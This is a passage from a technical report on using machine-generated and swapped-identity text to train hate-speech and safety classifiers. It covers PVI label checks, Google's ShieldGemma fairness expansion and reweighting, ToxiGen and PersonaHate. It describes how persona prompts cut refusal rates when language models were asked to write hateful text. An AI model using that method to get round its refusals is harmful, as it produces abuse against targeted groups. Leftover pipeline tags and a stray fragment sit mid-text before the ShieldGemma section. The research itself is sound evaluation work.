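These errors probably do more damage than the same number of random ones. Suppose that 100 hateful posts contain a certain kind of abuse and that a share *f* of the edits leaves it in place. The classifier then trains on 100 examples of this abuse with the label "hateful" and 100*f* with the label "harmless". If it has nothing else to go on, the score that minimizes its loss is

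*s* = 100 / (100 + 100*f*) = 1 / (1 + *f*).

With perfect edits, the classifier gives the abuse a score of 1. The score falls to 0.70 at ChatGPT's failure rate of 42%, and to 0.54 at a failure rate of 84%, which is barely enough to flag the abuse at a threshold of 0.5. The classifier also learns to give weight to whatever trivial word the program changed.

Refusals caused another kind of error. When the team asked ChatGPT to turn harmless text into hate speech, it sometimes replied that it could not comply. The team tried to filter out these replies, but some entered the training set as examples of hate speech, including one that urged people to communicate with "kindness, respect, and empathy". ChatGPT's failure rate was much lower on the sexism task, perhaps partly because that task never required it to write anything sexist.

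### Finding wrong labels with pointwise V-information

The team found many of these cases with a measure called pointwise V-information, or PVI, which estimates how much a text helps a particular kind of model to predict its label. One model reads the text. Another gets a blank input, so it can only learn how common each label is. For a text with a given label,

PVI = log₂ *p*(label | text) − log₂ *p*(label | blank).

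If half the texts are hateful, the blank model gives each label a probability of 0.5. A text has a PVI of 1 if the other model gives its assigned label a probability of 1, and a PVI of 0 if that probability stays at 0.5. The PVI is negative if the text makes the model favour the opposite label. This often happens when the assigned label is wrong, because the model has learned from the rest of the data how such texts are usually labelled.

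Flan-T5's sentence about men and risk had a PVI of −1.91, so the model used to calculate PVI gave "non-sexist" a probability of about 13%. The lowest PVI for hate speech was −4.38, for a refusal to which the model gave about a 2% probability of being "hateful". The team trained the model for only two passes over the data to keep it from memorizing wrong labels.

Sen and colleagues then used a regression to estimate which properties of an edit were associated with high or low PVI. For sexism, Polyjuice and Flan-T5 edits had a PVI almost 0.3 lower than human edits with similar properties. Adding a gender word also lowered PVI, often because the model had replaced one gender word with another and left the sexism intact.

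PVI can be low for a correct label and high for a wrong one. One of the five lowest values for sexism belongs to "women sportscasters don't bug me", which Flan-T5 made by adding "don't" to a complaint. Its label, "non-sexist", seems right. One of the five highest values for hate speech belongs to a ChatGPT edit that calls the coronavirus a "filthy disease". The edit is labeled "hateful", although it attacks a virus, not a group of people. All five of the top-scoring edits came from ChatGPT and contain the word "filthy", so the classifier had probably learned to treat that word as a sign of hate.

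A consistent mistake can therefore look like a very easy example. A developer who uses PVI to choose edits for human review should also check some with high scores. OpenAI's audits of texts where a model's prediction differed from the label would also miss mistakes the model had learned, since it would predict the same wrong labels.

### More false alarms on harmless posts

Even an edit that correctly flips the label can contribute to identity bias. In the example about engineering teachers, the classifier learns that "female" separates a sexist sentence from a harmless one, and may then flag a harmless sentence that contains the word. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, looked for this effect using human edits, so edits that failed to flip the label can't explain much of what they found.

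They trained one set of classifiers on original posts and another on originals and edits. For testing, they took posts from other datasets and kept only those with identity terms or, for sexism, gendered words. They also used HateCheck. The BERT classifiers had these error rates:

| Test | Training data | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, outside posts | Originals | 36% | 44% | 0.60 |
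| Hate speech, outside posts | With edits | 43% | 24% | 0.65 |
| Sexism, outside posts | Originals | 16% | 64% | 0.57 |
| Sexism, outside posts | With edits | 37% | 33% | 0.65 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Originals | 24% | 35% | 0.67 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | With edits | 8% | 13% | 0.88 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Originals | 32% | 57% | 0.49 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | With edits | 49% | 41% | 0.53 |

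Macro-F1 rose in all four tests, but the false positive rate also rose in three of them. On the outside posts about sexism, the false positive rate more than doubled. About half of those posts were sexist, which makes the trade-off look better than it would on a real platform. If 1% of 10,000 posts with gendered words were sexist, the classifier would catch 31 more sexist posts with the edits but also flag about 2,080 more harmless ones.

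Some of this may have little to do with identity words. The edits made the classifiers flag more harmful and harmless posts, as lowering the threshold would. The outside posts all contained identity or gendered words, so they could not be compared with harmless posts that lacked them. A fairer test would adjust the thresholds until each classifier caught the same share of harmful posts, then compare false alarms on posts with and without identity words.

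The hate speech results on HateCheck are the exception, since both kinds of error fell by more than half. Sen and colleagues found that the sentences only the classifier trained with edits got right included positive statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". About 55% of the edits in the hate speech dataset changed an emotional word, which can leave the group's name in both versions. Training with edits did not help logistic regression in the same way. It weighs words separately and ignores their order, and its false positive rate on the same test rose from 45% to 50%.

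### Which words the editor changes

The choice of word matters. For example, suppose a training set has 200 sexist and 200 harmless posts, and "women" appears in 100 of the sexist posts and 50 of the harmless ones. If the developer replaces 100 random harmless posts with edited versions of 100 sexist posts, about 25 of the 50 original harmless posts that mention women remain.

| Training set | Sexist posts with "women" | Harmless posts with "women" | Share sexist |
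|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Edits delete "women" | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| Edits keep "women" and change something else | 100 | 75 | 57% |

When an edit makes a sexist sentence harmless by deleting the gender word, that word becomes a stronger predictor of sexism. Keeping the word and changing the rest of the sentence adds the harmless mentions that the original data lacked. The researchers trained their sexism classifiers on sets in which edited sentences replaced half of the original harmless ones.

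They also compared edits that changed the identity or gender word with edits that made a more general change, such as adding a negation. Edits made up 20% of the training data here. On HateCheck, BERT classifiers trained on identity-word edits had the highest false positive rates for both tasks. An equal mix of the two kinds reduced false positives for hate speech without lowering F1. The ranking was less clear on the outside posts, although identity-word edits again produced the most false positives for hate speech.

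The differences were smaller on posts from the original sexism dataset. BERT flagged 29% of harmless posts with gendered words after training on edits to those words, 27% after training on the more general edits and 25% after training on the mix. Without edits, it flagged 21%, so all three sets of edits increased false alarms on this test, and the mix increased them least. The corresponding figures for hate speech (8%, 0% and 2%) come from only 40 harmless posts, so they represent about three mistakes, none and one.

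A more capable generator won't necessarily avoid this problem. In the 2023 experiment, ChatGPT and the human editors both tended to delete gender words to make a post harmless. Edits that added an identity term to make a post hateful were easier for the classifier to learn from, and Sen and colleagues warn that this could strengthen the classifier's link between identity terms and hate. Their main results are macro-F1 scores, which don't show false alarms separately. Developers could prompt the generator to keep the group's name and change what the post says about the group.

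### Newer generators

Language models have become better at flipping labels since the ChatGPT experiment. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports that, with a simple prompt, GPT-3.5 flipped 49% to 59% of labels across three datasets, and GPT-4 flipped 78% to nearly 100%.

Scores like these depend on who decides whether the label has changed. In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 90 native English speakers labeled edits by five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model and method, they judged that 42% to 73% of edits to film reviews and 62% to 87% of edits to news stories had reached the opposite label. On a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they judged that every edit had worked. Larger models weren't reliably better.

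The researchers also had other language models judge the edits. Even the best kind of judge was off by an average of 22.78 percentage points, and on film reviews the judges usually counted more successful flips than people did. A developer who relied on these judges would have included many failed edits in the training set. The researchers concluded that people still need to check the labels.

Another option is to let the generator retry failed edits. In *iFlip* (2026), Wang, Wang and Feldhus had a generator edit a text, ran a classifier on the result, and sent the text back with feedback if the classifier's prediction hadn't changed. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, this raised the flip rate on film reviews from 58.5% for simple prompting to as much as 98.5%.

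On film reviews, automatic edits were about as useful for training classifiers as human edits, but on the sentence task they were less useful. Classifiers trained only on original reviews were 77.9% accurate, compared with 92.7% with human edits and 93.1% with the best version of *iFlip*. On the sentence task, where editors changed the second sentence, accuracy was 40.9% without edits, 58.4% with human edits and 44.1% with the best automatic edits. Hate speech may be closer to the sentence task than to the simpler film review task, because whether a post is hateful can depend on implication and context.

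Repeated attempts can also produce mislabeled moderation data, because the loop in *iFlip* stops when the classifier changes its prediction, whether or not the true label has changed. If a classifier already treats "gay" as a sign of hate, deleting that word from an abusive post might be enough to end the loop, and the remaining abuse would enter the training set as harmless. Similarly, inserting "gay" into a harmless post might be enough to get it labeled hateful. Both errors would strengthen the bias that the edits were meant to correct.

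Generators may also do better if they don't have to keep their edits small. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a model rewrite film reviews more freely, as long as it kept the main things they mentioned. Sentiment classifiers trained on these rewrites did better than those trained on other automatic edits, and on most tests with other kinds of text they also beat those trained on human edits. For moderation, a freer rewrite is more likely to remove all the abuse, but it shares fewer words with the original, so the classifier can again learn differences in style.

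text's absence of any, so none remain.
- Style: there are no fragments, imperatives, jokes or punchy endings. The last sentence gives the checks a developer would need to make.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Work on hate speech also suggests that the method matters as much as the model. *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy* (2025) describes how to steer Flan-T5-Large, the same model whose edits had failed so often in 2023. Edits made this way gave the best macro-F1 on two of three test sets and in some cases beat edits from GPT-4o-mini, a newer OpenAI model. These comparisons are between automatic methods, so they don't show how close the edits come to human ones. Generating pairs in bulk is also no longer difficult. *LLM in the Loop* used GPT-4o-mini to build a set of more than 8,000 hateful posts with harmless rewrites.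 The set was meant for training models to rewrite hate speech, and a developer who wanted to train a classifier on it would still need to check that the rewrites were harmless and how many of them still named the group.

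## Identity swaps in Google's safety classifiers

An identity swap is easier to make than a label-flipping edit because the developer can keep the original label. Two Google projects from 2024, which shared three contributors, used language models to make swaps in bulk. The first released a family of moderation models but did not show what effect the swaps had. The second reported large fairness gains, but it had combined the swaps with another technique.

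### How ShieldGemma's developers built their training set

*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three classifiers with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, built from Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. The developer supplies a text and a written policy, and the classifier estimates whether the text breaks the policy. The score is the probability of the answer "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

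The team started with 134,000 examples, nearly all synthetic. Gemini, Google's main language model, supplied harmful topics and uses. A generator then wrote 50,000 user prompts and 50,000 prompts with chatbot responses, combining these topics and uses with a type of harm and a place. For another 20,000 examples, one model suggested how to make a batch more varied or difficult, and a second model wrote new examples accordingly. The last 14,000 came from Anthropic's public dataset of conversations with AI assistants.

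The generator didn't always produce the harm it was asked for. In one case, it was asked for hate speech about chefs and wrote a prompt for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Chefs are not a protected group under the policy. OpenAI had taken the labels for its bulk synthetic text from the prompts, and its classifier got worse. Zeng and colleagues instead had three people label each example and used the majority label.

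To make this affordable, they first cut the 134,000 examples to 15,000, which reduced the work from 402,000 ratings to 45,000. They grouped similar examples and had an earlier Gemma model estimate the probability that each one broke a policy. They chose mostly examples with scores near 0.5, spread across the groups, and kept 10% of those with more confident scores in case the model was wrong. This selection may have left some identity bias uncorrected. If the earlier model confidently flagged a harmless sentence about gay people, the sentence would probably have been dropped, and a human rater would never have corrected the mistake.

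The team trained on 10,500 of the labelled examples and tested on 4,500. Raters marked 895 of the test examples as hate speech, 383 as dangerous content, 360 as sexual and 239 as harassment, so the generation step had made these harms common. Violence and obscenity, which it did not target, stayed rare at 70 and 40 examples. Self-harm has no category of its own. The team counts instructions for suicide as dangerous content, alongside weapons and terrorism, and does not report separate results for suicide instructions.

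The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma outperformed Meta's first Llama Guard, which was trained on a similar number of examples, on two outside datasets. Its AUPRC was 0.907 on OpenAI's public moderation set, compared with 0.847 for Llama Guard, and 0.782 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, compared with 0.626. Mostly synthetic data can therefore train a good classifier, but it's unclear how much of ShieldGemma's lead came from that data, because the two classifiers have different base models and Zeng and colleagues didn't train a version of ShieldGemma on real text alone.

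### The fairness expansion step

After the raters had finished, the team enlarged the training set with what it calls fairness expansion:

1. A language model looks for identity terms in an example, such as "male" or "Japanese".
2. If it finds one, the program picks another term at random from the same category, such as a different ethnicity.
3. A language model, with a few worked examples in its prompt, rewrites the text with the new term and corrects the grammar.
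4. People audit the results and remove bad ones.
5. The new text gets the label of the original.

The effect on the data depends on how many swaps the developer makes. Suppose a training set has 100 texts about each of four religious groups, and 60 of the texts about Muslims are harmful, compared with 10 about each of the other groups.

| Training set | Harmful share, Muslims | Harmful share, each other religion |
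|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 60% | 10% |
| Plus one random swap per text | 35% | 18% |
| Every text in versions for all four religions | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The team seems to have made one random swap per text, which narrows the gap from 50 points to 17. Only the full set of versions closes it. Even then, naming any religion makes a harmful label more likely if 5% of the texts that name no religion are harmful. Swaps can therefore make a classifier treat groups alike but still flag texts about all of them too often. Dixon's team at Jigsaw had avoided this by matching the toxic share of texts containing each term to the overall share.

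Whether ShieldGemma's swaps worked is unknown, because Zeng and colleagues didn't train a version without them and give no scores by group. They also don't say how many swapped examples they added or how many the auditors rejected. They warn that a swap may make an example's label wrong. Google writes in its *Model Page* for ShieldGemma that its safety evaluation focused mainly on fairness and that the models "met internal guidelines", but it publishes neither the guidelines nor the results.

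### Correcting classifiers that cannot be retrained

Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) measured fairness in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*. They wanted to correct biased classifiers without retraining them, since a company usually can't retrain somebody else's classifier. They used a random forest, a model that combines many small decision trees, to turn the scores from three existing classifiers into new scores for hate, toxicity, sexual content and violence. One of the classifiers was Detoxify, a public toxicity model, and the other two were internal to Google. The forest's only input is 34 scores from these classifiers.

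The existing classifiers were biased. In slides with the same title, Joshi, Sturman and colleagues (2024) report that Detoxify gave "Lucas is a wonderful asian man" a score of 0.00036 and the same sentence with "black" instead of "asian" a score of 0.19. A forest trained on such scores can inherit the bias. In the team's baseline, two biased scores, "identity attack" and "sensitive topic", accounted for 32.5% and 39% of the hate prediction.

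The team first trained this baseline on OpenAI's public moderation set, relabelled under the team's own policy, and on prompts written by PaLM, an older Google language model. The team then had PaLM rewrite each text for the other groups in the same identity category, so that every group appeared in the same contexts with the same labels. Finally, it trained a new forest on the enlarged set, with extra weight on the groups that the baseline had treated worst.

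The forest receives only scores, not words, so it can learn which scores to rely on but not that "black" is harmless. In the original data, a high "identity attack" score may have coincided with a hateful label often enough to be useful. In the swapped data, the two sentences about Lucas have different "identity attack" scores but the same label, so the score predicts the label less well, and training makes the forest rely more on other scores. As expected, the influence of both biased scores fell. If all 34 scores shared the same bias, the forest would have no better score to use, a limitation Sturman and colleagues acknowledge.

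### Measuring the gaps

The team used two fairness measures, neither of which needs a threshold. The first is average counterfactual variance, or ACV. A counterfactual set is a group of texts that differ only in the identity they mention. If *C*ᵢ is the list of scores a classifier gives to the texts in set *i*, and there are *N* sets, then

ACV = (1/*N*) Σ Var(*C*ᵢ).

The baseline gave a hate score of 0.39 to one of the team's examples, a request for a funny meme that celebrates Jewish culture. With "Catholic" in place of "Jewish", the score was 0.02. The variance of the two scores was about 0.034. After debiasing, the scores were 0.01 and 0.00, and the variance was 0.000025.

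Because variance squares differences, it exaggerates improvements. Halving the gap between two scores cuts their variance by three quarters. A classifier can also improve its ACV just by giving everything lower scores, so ACV, like the equality difference, needs to be paired with an accuracy measure.

ACV doesn't show which group is worse off. For that, the team used sliced averages, the mean score for texts about one group with one true label:

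SA(*s* | safe) = mean score of the safe texts that mention group *s*.

A high average on safe texts suggests false alarms, and a low average on unsafe texts suggests missed abuse. Each group appears in the same sentences, so a difference between the groups' averages should come from the identity term rather than from what people write about the group.

The groups were broad, which can hide a bias against one term. Sexual orientation, for instance, was divided only into heterosexual and non-heterosexual. In tests of commercial moderation services, *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports a mean counterfactual fairness score of −0.24 for "Gay" and −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+", where zero means no difference.

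### Fair Data Reweighting

Sturman and colleagues used the sliced averages to decide which groups needed more training examples. The technique, Fair Data Reweighting, first turns each group's average into a loss *L*. For safe texts the loss is the average score itself, and for unsafe texts it is 1 minus the average score. The program then draws extra examples about group *i* with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(β*L*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*L*ⱼ).

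The setting β controls how strongly the draw favors the worst-treated groups. Suppose safe texts about Black people score 0.30 on average, safe texts about Asian people score 0.10, and there are no other groups. The share of extra safe examples that are about Black people is then about 55% with β = 1, 88% with β = 10, and more than 99.9% with β = 50. A second setting, λ, is the weight of the extra examples in training, compared with 1 for the rest. The program makes separate draws for safe and unsafe texts, so the developer can focus on either false alarms or missed abuse.

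The team tested β on unsafe texts about sexual orientation. The largest gap between group averages was 0.122 with β = 1 and 0.118 with β = 10. It fell to 0.074 with β = 50 and only slightly further, to 0.070, with β = 500. A strong preference for the worst-treated group narrowed the gap, but about 60% of it remained.

### Results for hate and violence

Sturman and colleagues compared the debiased forest with the baseline on the original test set and on a swapped one:

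| Harm | ACV | AUPRC, original test set | AUPRC, swapped test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | −66.2% | −1.8% | +13.9% |
| Violence | −61.9% | −0.1% | +12.8% |

The researchers report only percentage changes, not the underlying scores. Their text gives smaller gains on the swapped set than their table does, 13.71% for hate and 10.99% for violence, but their slides match the table. They publish no fairness results for toxicity or sexual content, the forest's other two outputs.

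The square root of the variance gives a better idea of how much the gaps shrank. A 66.2% fall in variance means that scores within a set were typically about 42% closer together, and the figure for violence is about 38%. These are real improvements, but much smaller than the nearly complete repair in the Jewish and Catholic example, which the researchers chose as one of the method's successes.

The rise in AUPRC is evidence that the forest did more than lower its scores, because AUPRC depends only on how a classifier ranks texts. Individual examples suggest that false positives and false negatives both decreased. The hate score for a request for advice to someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The score for a request to write a threatening letter to a Latino person rose from 0.11 to 0.94.

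The experiment can't separate the effect of swapping from that of reweighting, because the team never trained a forest on the swapped data without the extra examples, or on reweighted data without swaps. The closest test varied λ for safe texts. With a weight of 1, ACV on safe texts fell by 29.5%. With a weight of 0.01, which almost switches the reweighting off, ACV rose by more than 2,000%. That rise may come from unbalanced training data rather than from the swaps. The extra unsafe examples presumably kept their normal weight, so the forest would have trained on far more unsafe text than safe text and may have raised its scores for all texts.

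### Swaps on their own

Garg and colleagues had already tested swaps without reweighting. They trained a small neural network on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, with and without swapped copies, and measured the average difference between its score for a comment and its scores for the swapped versions. They also tried counterfactual logit pairing, which adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a comment and its swapped version get different raw scores. This penalty pushes the two scores towards each other, while training on swapped copies only pushes each score towards its comment's label.

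| Training method | Gap, real harmless comments | Gap, harmless template sentences | Toxicity score, "Some people are gay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.98 |
| With swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.82 |
| With a strong penalty | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.14 |

The swapped copies reduced the gap on real comments by only 9% and increased it on the templates. They also raised the toxicity score for "Some people are straight" from 0.02 to 0.11. That increase would be expected, since swapping toxic comments along with harmless ones creates toxic examples with "straight" in place of "gay".

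Neither method helped much with identity terms that the researchers had left out of training. The gap for those terms was 0.091 with ordinary training, 0.087 with swapped copies and 0.076 with the strong penalty. A developer can't assume that swaps among a few religions will also protect religions left off the list.

These results make it more likely that reweighting contributed a good deal to Google's later gains, but they aren't conclusive because Garg and colleagues trained a neural network on words, while Sturman's team trained a forest of decision trees on other classifiers' scores. Still, ShieldGemma's developers used swaps without reweighting or a penalty, and the only direct test of that approach covered here found a small benefit at best.

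### Swaps that change the meaning

Garg and colleagues call swaps that may need a different label from the original asymmetric counterfactuals. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not. "Black power" and "white power" are political slogans with very different meanings. If a developer swaps such phrases and keeps the label, the classifier learns to ignore the word that makes one of them abusive.

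Garg and colleagues saw this happen. Of the 83 toxic comments that the ordinary network caught and the strongly penalized one missed, 27 would have changed meaning after a swap. The penalized network also caught 20 toxic comments that the ordinary one missed, and a swap would not have changed the meaning of any of them.

Swapping identity words in harmless comments is usually less likely to make their labels wrong, so the researchers tried applying the penalty only to those comments. The average score gap between a toxic comment and its swapped versions still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the network had learned to represent all the identity words in nearly the same way. Restricting the swaps to harmless text may therefore keep wrong labels out of the training data but still make the classifier less sensitive to phrases like "That's so gay".

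Sturman and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro check the swapped texts for awkward grammar and changes in meaning. For example, it might flag "How can I find a cool straight bar?", swapped from a harmless question about LGBTQ+ bars, because the new version could suggest a wish to exclude gay people. After manual review, the team removed 43 of about 16,000 prompts, or 0.27%. People seem to have reviewed mainly the texts the model had flagged, so the low figure could mean that bad swaps were rare or that the model missed them.

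The instructions to PaLM give some reason to suspect the second. They include "Indigenous people will dominate the world in a century. Sieg!" as an example of a good swap, but it reads like a Nazi slogan with a different group inserted. It may still break the policy, but people are unlikely to post it, and a classifier would learn little from it about how people abuse Indigenous people. Another example replaces "heterosexual" with "straight", which doesn't change the group.

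The same process produced the swapped test set, and its labels were also copied from the originals. If a swap turns a harmless sentence into an abusive one, the label remains "safe" and a classifier that recognizes the abuse is marked wrong. The 13.9% gain in AUPRC for hate therefore partly measures how well the new forest learned that swaps don't change labels. AUPRC fell slightly on the original test set, which had no swapped copies. An independent check would need sentences about each group that people had written or found, and labelled without reference to a counterpart.

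### ShieldGemma 2 and outside tests

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes Google's next version, an image classifier that covers sexual content, dangerous content and violence, but not hate. Gemini labelled its training data in place of human raters. The pipeline varies the gender and other characteristics of the people shown, but the paper doesn't describe a swap step like the one in the earlier experiment. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* repeats that the model met internal fairness guidelines, but the published evaluation gives no scores by group.

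The new team isolated the effect of one kind of synthetic data by training the new classifier with and without it. The team wrote image prompts that the first ShieldGemma, a text classifier, misjudged, and generated images from them. Adding these images to the training data raised F1 from 91.3% to 93.7% on dangerous content and from 82.3% to 85.0% on violence, but made no difference on sexual content. The internal test set was also synthetic, with about 500 images per policy.

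The closest thing to an outside fairness test of the original ShieldGemma is a study of slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested the 9-billion-parameter version and seven other models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, one each for Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the word as abuse or in a reclaimed sense, for example with pride or affection. ShieldGemma flagged too many reclaimed uses, and its F1 for recognizing them was 0.45.

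Adding a sentence to the policy to permit reclaimed language raised ShieldGemma's F1 to 0.64, the best result among the models built for moderation. Chance and Chang found that the sentence mostly lowered the model's scores for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for abusive ones, without making the model better at telling them apart. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labeled every post as reclaimed would have an F1 of about 0.74.

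Identity swaps could hardly have prevented these errors. A slur has no neutral equivalent for another group, and whether it is abusive depends on who says it to whom. ShieldGemma's standard policy also lists racial slurs as an example of hate speech, so some of the flags followed the policy. The result is little evidence about harmless sentences that contain "gay" or "Muslim", the kind that swaps are meant to protect. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports disparities for sentences of that kind in three other safety models, which flagged sentences mentioning transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those mentioning cisgender people.

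A swap test on ShieldGemma has to account for the model's sensitivity to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured how often its verdicts flipped when texts were paraphrased without changing their meaning. The 9-billion-parameter model flipped on 38.9% of the texts it had confidently rated unsafe, and the smallest model flipped on 53.1%. Those percentages may come from only a few dozen texts, and fewer than 1% of confidently safe verdicts flipped. Even so, a language model that swaps "Muslim" for "Hindu" may also change "mosque" to "temple" and tidy the grammar, and any of these edits could change the score. A fair test would include paraphrases that keep the group the same, to show how much of the change comes from rewording alone.

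## PersonaHate, a training set written and labelled by language models

Having people label every example, as ShieldGemma's developers did, limits how much synthetic text a developer can use. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) avoided most of that work by labelling each statement according to the prompt that produced it. They had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half from prompts for toxic text and half from prompts for harmless text. Each group had about as many statements of one kind as the other, so that its name would not predict the label. The researchers also wanted toxic text without slurs or swearing, because classifiers often miss such text, and 98.2% of the statements contain neither.

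Each prompt listed five sentences about a group, and GPT-3 added another. For 14,174 of the statements, an existing toxicity classifier also helped to choose the words. Each candidate for the next word, *w*, got the score

0.5 log *P*(*w* | text so far) + 0.5 log *P*(wrong label | text so far and *w*),

where the first probability came from GPT-3 and the second from the classifier. If the prompt was for harmless text, the wrong label was "toxic", so this method favored harmless sentences that the classifier would flag. A classifier with identity bias needs examples like these.

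Training on ToxiGen improved two existing classifiers on three human-written test sets. HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66, and the other classifier's rose by between 0.05 and 0.09. The gains were much larger on ToxiGen's own test set, where HateBERT went from 0.57 to 0.96.

Many of the labels were wrong. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025), which relabelled part of the dataset, calls its labels "particularly noisy". Crowd workers checked 8,960 of the training statements. For those that GPT-3 wrote without the classifier's help, they agreed with only 57.9% of the toxic labels and 90.0% of the harmless ones. At these rates, 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless prompts about one group would produce about 1,320 texts that people don't consider toxic, and 420 of them would be labelled toxic. Nearly a third of the acceptable statements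 about the group would therefore teach the classifier to flag mentions of that group.

### Personas, groups and generators

*PersonaHate* describes a larger dataset labelled by judge models. Eight language models wrote about 34 identity groups in the voices of imagined speakers, using personas that briefly described each speaker's beliefs, background and way of talking. The personas were meant to produce more varied text than a model writes when given the same request repeatedly.

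GPT-4o inferred about 306,000 personas from hateful posts on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. After removing near-duplicates, the team added 200,000 personas from a public collection that covers ordinary jobs and interests. It then chose 2,285 from the combined pool by farthest point sampling. This method starts with a random persona and repeatedly adds the one that differs most from its nearest neighbor among those already chosen, so the sample includes rare types of speaker.

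Each generator received a prompt for every combination of persona, group and attitude (positive or negative). That makes 2,285 × 34 × 2 = 155,380 prompts per generator, or 1,243,040 in total. Removing refusals and fragments left 791,283 texts. Generation required about $120 in fees and 40 hours on a graphics processor.

Personas made the text more varied. With GPT-4o-mini, they increased the average distance between texts from 0.42 to 0.58, where 0 means identical meaning. But the team never trained a classifier on text written without personas, so the effect of personas, the paper's main idea, on detection is unknown.

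### What the generators wrote and refused

Compliance, the share of prompts that produced a usable text, ranged from 12.3% to 99.2%.

| Generator | Usable texts | Compliance | Judged hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19,130 | 12.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31,223 | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 104,218 | 67.1% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 109,586 | 70.5% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (8B) | 111,018 | 71.4% | 15.2% |
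| Mistral (7B) | 122,592 | 78.9% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 139,326 | 89.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 154,190 | 99.2% | 18.7% |

Llama answered nearly every prompt, but at most about 37% of the prompts for negative views produced text the judges labelled hateful. GPT-4o-mini also usually answered, but wrote very little hate speech. If the labels had come from the prompts, as in ToxiGen, all this milder text would have entered the training set labelled as hateful.

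The three commercial models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini) supplied 20% of the texts but only 5.5% of the hateful ones. The team later balanced the training set by group and label, but doesn't mention balancing it by generator. If it drew texts at random within each label, about four in five of the commercial models' texts in that set are harmless, compared with fewer than half of the others. A classifier could then learn to treat the commercial models' style as a sign that a text is harmless. The bullying data that came partly from the chatbot Pi carries the same risk.

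The team also reports that personas reduced refusals. When asked directly for hateful text, GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of the time, and Gemini and Claude always refused. With personas, GPT-4o-mini refused 29.5% of the time, Gemini 79.9% and Claude 87.7%. These three persona figures match the refusal rates from the full run to the decimal, although the team says the comparison used only 3,400 prompts per model. Half of the prompts in the full run asked for positive views, which a model has less reason to refuse. If the persona figures came from the full run, they overstate the effect of the personas.

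Newer models may be less useful as generators. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about the same 34 groups. Three of the researchers labelled the results by hand to produce HateBenchSet, which contains 7,838 texts, 3,641 of them hateful. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with some of the same models and three newer ones. GPT-4 had written more than 300 hateful texts for the original study but wrote none for the new one. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b also wrote none in 1,836 attempts each, while an open-weight Mistral model wrote 1,253. A developer who wants hateful examples may have to rely on a few permissive models, which would narrow the mix of styles.

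### Six judges and a four-vote threshold

Six judge models labelled every text: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 2, OpenAI's moderation model and Meta's Llama Guard 3. A text counted as hateful if at least four judged it hateful. The first four models also generated texts, so they judged some of their own writing. If the judges share mistakes, their six votes are weaker evidence than six independent opinions.

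The team chose the threshold by testing the judges on HateXplain, a set of human-labelled posts from Twitter and Gab. Requiring four votes gave the highest F1, 82.1, barely better than Claude or Gemini alone (81.8 each). Precision was 74.2%, recall 91.8% and accuracy 82.6%, which together imply that the judges flagged about 24% of the harmless posts, though human labellers may have wrongly marked some of these as harmless. Requiring five votes would have reduced that rate to about 13% but lowered recall to 79.1%. The team chose the threshold with the best F1 and so accepted many more false alarms in its training labels.

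Three people then checked 400 of the generated texts. Their majority view matched the judges' label on 87.0% of them. The match rate was 98.2% on the 281 texts where all three people agreed, and about 61%, not far above chance, on the other 119. The team selected the 400 texts from every level of agreement among the judges, so the share of difficult cases in the whole dataset may be different.

The judges labelled 13.9% of all texts hateful, from 3.5% of those about atheists to 27.0% of those about Jews. To keep these differences out of the training data, the team drew 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts for each group. Only atheists and heterosexual people had too few hateful texts, so for those two groups the team drew fewer of both kinds, in equal numbers. The final set has 67,452 texts, half of them hateful.

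This keeps any one group's name from predicting the label within the set. But every prompt was for somebody's opinion of a group, so the set probably has few texts that mention a group in passing, such as a post about a Muslim neighbor's new car. It also has few texts that aren't about any group. A classifier trained only on this set therefore learns from few examples of the ordinary posts in which most false alarms would occur.

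### Results on human-written and machine-written tests

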